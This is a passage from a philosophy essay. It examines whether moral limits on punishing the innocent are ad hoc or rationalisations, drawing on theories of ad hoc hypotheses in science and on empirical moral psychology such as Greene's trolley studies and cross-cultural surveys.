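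A critic who wants both a high threshold and working courts therefore has reason to side with Tenenbaum and treat knowingly punishing an innocent person as different in kind from risking a mistaken conviction. He can then defend an ordinary conviction that has a small chance of being mistaken, even if it doesn't prevent dozens of crimes. But he can't use the same high threshold to reject the looser standard of proof, because a legislature that adopts that standard doesn't know which 40 people it will wrong.

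## Whether the limit is ad hoc or a rationalisation

Philosophers on every side of this debate have adjusted their theories to get the verdict they wanted. Suikkanen has to make acting justly worth more than four lives before Foot's judge may refuse to frame an innocent man to appease the mob. Moore needs the constraint to give way at a threshold somewhere between five lives and a nuclear war. Tenenbaum's view that risking a false conviction differs in kind from framing someone attracts critics of consequentialism partly because it allows courts to operate despite that risk.

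Opponents may call a limit on punishing the innocent ad hoc, meaning that its defenders added it only to escape the scapegoat case and that nothing else in the theory supports it. Or they may call it a rationalisation, meaning that its defenders were already sure that framing people is wrong and found their reasons afterwards. Either charge can be true without the other. Someone may discover an excellent argument for a belief he has held since childhood, and a philosopher with no feelings about scapegoats could still add an arbitrary clause to his theory to win a debate.

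### What "ad hoc" means

Suppose a theory holds that all bread nourishes, and that in August 1951 at least five people die after eating bread in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit. Somebody could save the theory by adding "except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". Smid points out in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* that this exception is true. Its fault is that it doesn't explain why that bread failed to nourish. A better theory is that bread nourishes unless it contains a poison. This bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus, so the better theory makes the same exception and also explains it.

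A consequentialist could be in the same position as the person who added the clause about the village. The rule "Do whatever has the best results, but never punish the innocent" might give the right verdict in every case and still be ad hoc.

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and he considered a hypothesis ad hoc if nobody could test it except against the evidence that had prompted it. His favourite example was a response to an 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that objects shrink slightly in the direction they travel, by just enough to hide the effect. Physicists found this suspicious, and Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, quotes Lorentz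 himself admitting that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was somewhat artificial. But Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that the hypothesis had a further consequence, which a later experiment had refuted, and Popper conceded that he could not dismiss the hypothesis as untestable.

Many philosophers instead ask for independent support, meaning evidence besides the observation that caused the trouble. The prediction of Neptune in the 1840s is a counterexample to this test. Astronomers proposed the planet only because Uranus was straying from its predicted path, yet there is no sign that anybody thought the proposal ad hoc before observers found the planet. Schindler's explanation is that Newton's mechanics already gave astronomers good reason to think another planet was pulling on Uranus.

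Imre Lakatos, who studied how research programmes develop, distinguished three ways a hypothesis can be ad hoc: it may make no new predictions, make predictions that nobody has confirmed, or have no place in the programme's plan for developing its theory. Schindler's account is closest to the third. He calls a hypothesis ad hoc if neither the theory it rescues nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it rather than its denial. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, gave up on defining the term and concluded that scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense. Schindler replies that if Hunt were right, scientists could patch any theory they liked and nobody would have grounds to object.

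Ethics has no experiments of this kind, but three questions still apply. Is there any reason to accept the limit apart from the scapegoat case? Does whatever supports it also settle other cases, including some where the answer might be unwelcome? Does the limit fit the theory's reasons for having moral rules at all? Fit matters most, because a claim can cover many cases and still be ad hoc. Smid mentions a parapsychologist who says that psychic powers are disturbed whenever a sceptic is watching. He can apply this claim to any number of failed experiments, but it doesn't explain any of them.

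### The rule for officials

Quinton's definition of punishment does badly on these questions. Ordinary usage gives it some support, but it excludes the scapegoat much as the clause about the village excludes the bread, and it doesn't explain why a judge may not hang an innocent man and call it something other than punishment.

The two-level view does much better. Hare defends a firm rule because people under pressure misjudge consequences, which is plausible whether or not one has heard of Foot's judge. The same reason rules out a police officer planting drugs on a man he is sure is guilty, though the man's innocence is not at issue, and doctors killing one patient for the sake of others. The rule also fits consequentialism, since its purpose is to bring about good results.

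The weak point is how defenders of the limit use the facts. Nielsen argued that word of a framing would get out. Suppose a critic makes the secret safer, and the defender replies that the judge will confess on his deathbed. The critic rules that out, and the defender replies that guilt will make him a worse judge. Each reply may be true, but a defender who always finds one more harm, always just large enough, is protecting his theory from counterexamples in the ad hoc way Popper criticised. We can check his estimates by asking whether he would use them in other cases. If he believes that a government can hide a spy's identity for forty years, he can't also assume that a judge's secret will be out within a month.

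Smart avoided this fault by accepting the verdict on McCloskey's sheriff instead of looking for further harms.

### Kaufman's charge against mixed theories

Whitley Kaufman argued in a 2008 article, and again in a book four years later, that mixed theories of punishment are ad hoc. For a brief period in the mid-twentieth century, he writes, many people believed that they had finally solved the problem of punishment. They took from utilitarianism the idea that punishment exists to prevent crime, and from retributivism the idea that it must respond to a past wrong and be in proportion to it. Kaufman, in *The Mixed Theory of Punishment*, calls this solution "utterly ad hoc". He thinks it separates utilitarianism and retributivism arbitrarily, and that neither side can accept the result. Retributivists will object that punishment does not have a utilitarian purpose, and utilitarians will object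 to arbitrary limits on maximising utility.

The usual reply is Hart's point that we can ask separately why we should have an institution of punishment and whom it may punish, and that the answers may differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* adds that we can also ask how severe a punishment should be and what form it should take. Hoskins (2020), in *Hybrid Theories of Punishment*, argues that separating the questions in this way is a more resilient strategy than people often acknowledge and that the standard objections to it fail.

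People reason like this outside the criminal law too. Medical research aims to cure diseases, yet researchers may not experiment on people who have not consented, and hardly anyone thinks this limit must follow from that aim. So a limit can come from somewhere other than the purpose without being arbitrary.

But separating the questions shows only that their answers could differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could also reverse the usual arrangement by combining a retributivist purpose with consequentialist limits, such as a rule that punishment must not increase crime. Both arrangements separate the questions in the same way, so anyone who prefers Hart's has to argue for each half of it.

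Hart can show that his limit is not ad hoc, because his principle of fair opportunity applies to much more than scapegoating. It also counts against strict liability, which may be a cheap and effective way to enforce rules about food or pollution. A principle added just to protect scapegoats would be unlikely to have that inconvenient implication.

Altman also argues for the two halves separately. He thinks consequentialism alone can't account for the law's role in condemning wrongdoing on behalf of a community, and retributivism alone isn't enough because any plausible legal system has to serve other values too. If punishing a man means condemning him for what he did, there is something wrong with punishing a man who did nothing, whether or not it would appease a mob.

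Kaufman's charge therefore fails against Hart and Altman if he means that their limits are arbitrary. It has more force against someone who began as a utilitarian. A utilitarian who adds fairness to defendants as a separate value gives up the belief that only well-being matters in itself, and he should admit that he has changed his theory rather than repaired it.

### Numbers put in by hand

Rule consequentialists derive the ban on framing innocent people from the same test that gives them rules about promises and theft, so the ban has support apart from the scapegoat case and settles many other cases. Whether it also fits the theory's own reasons depends on whether Hooker's replies to the incoherence objection succeed. If they do, the ban is not ad hoc.

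Some details of Hooker's theory look more suspicious. He plainly left out the burden of converting adults to keep racists' attachment to their rules from counting in those rules' favour. Still, there is another reason for the choice, since a person asking which morality people should have can reasonably start with those who have none yet. The figure of 90 per cent is harder to defend, because Hooker can explain why it should be below 100 but not why it should be 90 rather than 85.

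Physicists have made a similar complaint about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. The theory does not determine many of the numbers it contains, so physicists had to set them by hand to match experimental results. Some philosophers thought the complaint would no longer apply once experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. Schindler disagrees, because the discovery showed that the particle exists but did not explain the numbers.

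Several theories in this debate also contain numbers put in by hand, such as the value Suikkanen gives to acting justly. Portmore's *m* and *n* are also examples. They are the numbers of murders, by others and by oneself respectively, that a person may not prevent by committing one murder. Even if we became certain that Foot's judge must refuse, that would not explain these numbers, just as finding the Higgs boson did not explain the numbers in the physicists' theory.

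Portmore acknowledges that philosophers developed theories of this kind to keep what they found attractive in the structure of classical utilitarianism while avoiding at least some of its counterintuitive verdicts. That motive doesn't show that the theories are wrong. But the general technique of counting any forbidden act as a bad outcome gives no support to the results. It would work equally well for an arbitrary duty, such as one requiring the judge to frame people on Tuesdays, so it doesn't explain any particular verdict.

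Portmore's own theory does not rely on the technique alone. His account of treating someone as a mere means also settles the cases of Juan's headache and the five false death warrants, which have little to do with mobs. Those verdicts come from a view about the worth of persons that many people hold on other grounds. The only ad hoc part of his theory is the numbers at which the priority gives way.

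### Thresholds

Critics of consequentialism who allow an exception for catastrophes face the same difficulty. Portmore shows how they could state the exception precisely by including it in the description of the forbidden act. They could forbid intentionally killing an innocent, non-threatening person against his will without thereby producing at least 1,000 units of good. Similarly, they could forbid taking more than an *n* chance of murdering someone unless doing so saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives.

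In Portmore's example, Paola can spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 lives but has a 0.5 chance of killing Aditya, an innocent bystander. The rule multiplies the chance of killing him by 1,000, so she may spin the wheel only if it would save at least 500 people. The rule is exact and gives an answer in endless other cases. But all its answers depend on the figure of 1,000, and the idea that persons have dignity does not make that figure more suitable than 200 or 50,000.

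Believing that there is some threshold isn't ad hoc. Most people think that the duties to keep promises, respect property and tell the truth must also give way when enough is at stake, so a ban on punishing the innocent that never gave way would need more explaining than one that does. Only the position of the threshold lacks support. A defender could compare it with the quantum of energy, which Max Planck introduced to make his theory of heat radiation match the measurements. Schindler accepts that this was ad hoc, but thinks that such a hypothesis can be worth keeping when nothing better is available. Planck's hypothesis led physicists to look for a theory that explained it. An unexplained threshold may likewise be the best anyone has for now, but philosophers have been looking for an explanation for several decades and may not find one.

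Another way to protect an exceptionless ban is to hold that catastrophes fall outside morality. Portmore mentions this view, on which framing a man to prevent a nuclear war would be neither permissible nor impermissible, just as a table is neither. By Smid's standard, the view is ad hoc until somebody explains why morality stops applying exactly where the most lives are at stake. It also gives the official no guidance when he most needs it.

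### Whether reflective equilibrium excuses the fitting

A defender may reasonably ask what a moral theory is supposed to fit, if not moral convictions. Hooker relies on this thought when he defends rule consequentialism by reflective equilibrium. Dale Miller, whom Rajczi quotes, calls Hooker's method "inherently conservative" and suspects that Hooker overestimates how many of our convictions we could still trust after reflection. Miller also accuses him of seeking only a narrow equilibrium, in which principles and judgments fit each other. A wide equilibrium must also fit other things we know, such as how courts work and where our convictions came from.

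Hooker uses the conviction that judges must not frame people as evidence for his theory, and then uses the theory to explain why they must not. This isn't circular, because justifying a belief is different from explaining a fact. Smid shows the difference with an example about rain. Seeing that it is raining justifies my belief that it is, but doesn't explain why it is raining. In the same way, our conviction about the judge can be a reason to accept a theory, and the theory can then explain what makes the framing wrong.

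Still, the method can make an ad hoc theory look respectable. Suppose a philosopher sets Suikkanen's value for acting justly at 5 lives, so that Foot's judge should not frame one man to save five hostages, a net gain of four lives. At that value, the judge should frame him if the mob has seven hostages, because the net gain is then six. If the philosopher accepts this result, or finds that 5 also gives sensible answers in cases about surgeons and shipwrecks, he has learned something by fitting the theory to his convictions. If he instead raises the value to 7, and then to 10 when someone adds more hostages, he is only recording verdicts he has already reached.

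Reflective equilibrium supports a theory when the theory could have failed, either because its author was prepared to give up a conviction or because it gives plausible verdicts on cases he had not used to build it. The method doesn't always lead to the limit, since Smart followed much the same procedure and ended up agreeing that the sheriff should frame the man.

### How a belief starts and whether it is justified

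The origin of a belief counts against it when the person would have believed it, and found reasons for it, even if it were false. A detective may suspect a man because he dislikes his face. If he then finds the victim's blood on the man's coat, the blood is still evidence. But if he finds only that the man seemed nervous and had once quarrelled with somebody, his dislike matters a great deal, because he could have found as much against almost anyone.

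In his 2008 essay *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argued that deontology, the kind of ethics that emphasises rules and duties and sets moral limits on pursuing good results, is largely an exercise in "moral rationalization". He thought consequentialism comes from more "cognitive" processes that are more likely to involve genuine reasoning. He presented these as strictly empirical claims and warned that his argument would be speculative and not conclusive.

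Much of the evidence came from later versions of Foot's tram case. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but many would not push a man off a footbridge into its path to save five. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of two groups of nine people while they judged dilemmas. Stories of direct personal harm, like the footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. In a later experiment, people had to watch for a particular digit on a screen while they decided. This slowed only their consequentialist answers, by about three quarters of a second, although it did not change how often they gave each kind of answer.

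These results suggest that emotion plays a part in people's refusal to push the man. To discredit the refusal, Greene also has to show that the emotion responds to something morally irrelevant. He first thought it responded to being close to the victim, and later to using the force of one's own muscles. *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?*, a reply to Greene, notes this change and reports that he has since admitted that such judgments depend on whether a harm is intended or merely foreseen.

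That admission matters for the scapegoat case because Foot's judge uses no physical force himself. He signs an order and an executioner carries it out, so people who condemn the judge can't be reacting to his use of force. They may be reacting to his intention that an innocent man die, or to his lie about the man, and neither is obviously morally irrelevant. Greene's work on the footbridge case therefore does little to discredit the conviction that judges must not frame people.

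Greene also argued from evolution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines. On his account, natural selection gave people retributive emotions because these helped keep cooperation stable. It would be a remarkable coincidence if emotions that developed for that reason were also an accurate guide to what people deserve. Heinzelmann (2018) explains in *Deontology Defended* that Greene used empirical findings again in a 2013 book to argue that utilitarianism is superior to its Kantian rivals.

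This argument threatens the belief that wrongdoers ought to suffer. In the scapegoat case, however, the mob wants somebody to suffer, and the judge who refuses is resisting the emotion that Greene distrusts. Negative retributivists still face some difficulty, because their limit relies on the same idea of desert. Hart's appeal to fairness and Tomlin's appeal to rights don't need that idea, though a sceptic could also give an evolutionary explanation of our sense of fairness.

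### Order effects, harmless stories and other countries

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophical training protects people from rationalising. They asked more than 300 philosophers, and much larger groups of other academics and non-academics, to judge pairs of cases, such as the trolley and the footbridge, in different orders. Participants who saw the footbridge first were more likely to treat the two cases alike, and philosophers were about as susceptible to this as everyone else. The order also affected which general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

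This is awkward for anybody who uses that doctrine to distinguish Foot's judge from her tram driver. A philosopher who has just judged two cases differently may endorse a principle because it would make sense of those judgements, and believe he had held it all along. But some philosophers in the study must have moved away from the doctrine for equally poor reasons. The experiment shows that endorsements of principles are less stable than philosophers suppose, but it gives no reason to think that the unstable ones always favour the same side.

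In an unpublished but much-cited study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students about several stories, one of which described a brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception and are glad they did it. Most students condemned them. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out the harms they mentioned, many gave up their reasons but kept the verdict, and some said that they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. If people's horror at framing an innocent person works the same way, their appeals to rights and to trust in the courts may be rationalisations.

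Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged this interpretation. They found that many participants never accepted that the incest was harmless. These participants had a reason for their verdict, that such an act could easily have gone badly, but the interviewer had disallowed it. This supports Chappell's suspicion that readers of far-fetched counterexamples do not believe the stipulations, though the evidence comes from a very different story. Someone who condemns the judge after being told that the secret is perfectly safe may likewise not believe it.

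Kaiping Peng, John Doris and colleagues presented Americans of mainly European descent and people living in China with a version of the scapegoat case in which a police chief and a judge frame an innocent man to prevent ethnic riots. The Chinese participants were less inclined to say this was wrong, and more inclined to hold the potential rioters responsible for what happened to the man. Doris and Alexandra Plakias discussed the result in 2008, but the study remained unpublished, so it deserves less confidence than one might expect for such a well-known result.

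Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers to trolley dilemmas from 70,000 people in 42 countries. On average, 81 per cent of people in a country would divert the trolley and 51 per cent would push the man, and diverting was more acceptable than pushing in every country. People in China were among the least willing to do either. So if the Chinese participants judge the scapegoat's case less harshly, the explanation probably lies in how they think about courts, riots or collective responsibility, rather than in a greater readiness to sacrifice people. The claim that nearly everyone condemns the judge may still be too strong, and a critic of consequentialism who relies on that verdict should be prepared to explain why people who don't share it are mistaken.

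### Kahane's reply and what is left

In 2011, Guy Kahane replied to evolutionary arguments like Greene's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of this line of reply, such arguments seem to prove too much. Consequentialists also rely on intuitions, because they have to believe that some things are good and that we should respond to them in certain ways. Natural selection surely had something to do with our conviction that pain is bad. If it would be a coincidence for retributive intuitions to track moral truth, it would be just as much of a coincidence for this conviction to do so. Smart had run into a similar problem with his appeal to childhood training.

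Some consequentialists think that evolutionary explanations don't undermine their belief in equal concern for everyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection would not have favoured such concern, since people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would have left fewer descendants. Kahane answered that impartial concern isn't enough to tell us what to do. A judge who cares equally about the scapegoat and the hostages still needs to believe that death and suffering are bad for them, and evolution can explain that belief as easily as any other.

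This seems right, and it means that consequentialists can't use the evolutionary argument to dismiss the case against framing while keeping their own starting point. To discredit the verdict on the judge, they need evidence about that verdict itself, for example that it disappears once people believe that nobody will find out. But Kahane's reply protects the critics' conviction that framing is wrong only by putting it on the same footing as the conviction that pain is bad, so if the sceptical argument is sound, it undermines both. Nor does the reply help critics choose between desert, rights, fairness and respect as explanations of their conviction.

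The evolutionary explanation that undermines a retributivist's belief in desert may support a rule consequentialist's ban on punishing the innocent. If people came to feel horror at injustice because groups that felt it cooperated better, then the feeling developed because it was useful, and rule consequentialists think usefulness justifies a rule. But the explanation supports the ban only weakly. What helped small bands of hunters cooperate may not be best for a country with courts and prisons. People can also cooperate in injustice, as lynch mobs do, and natural selection favours whatever spreads, including hostility to outsiders.
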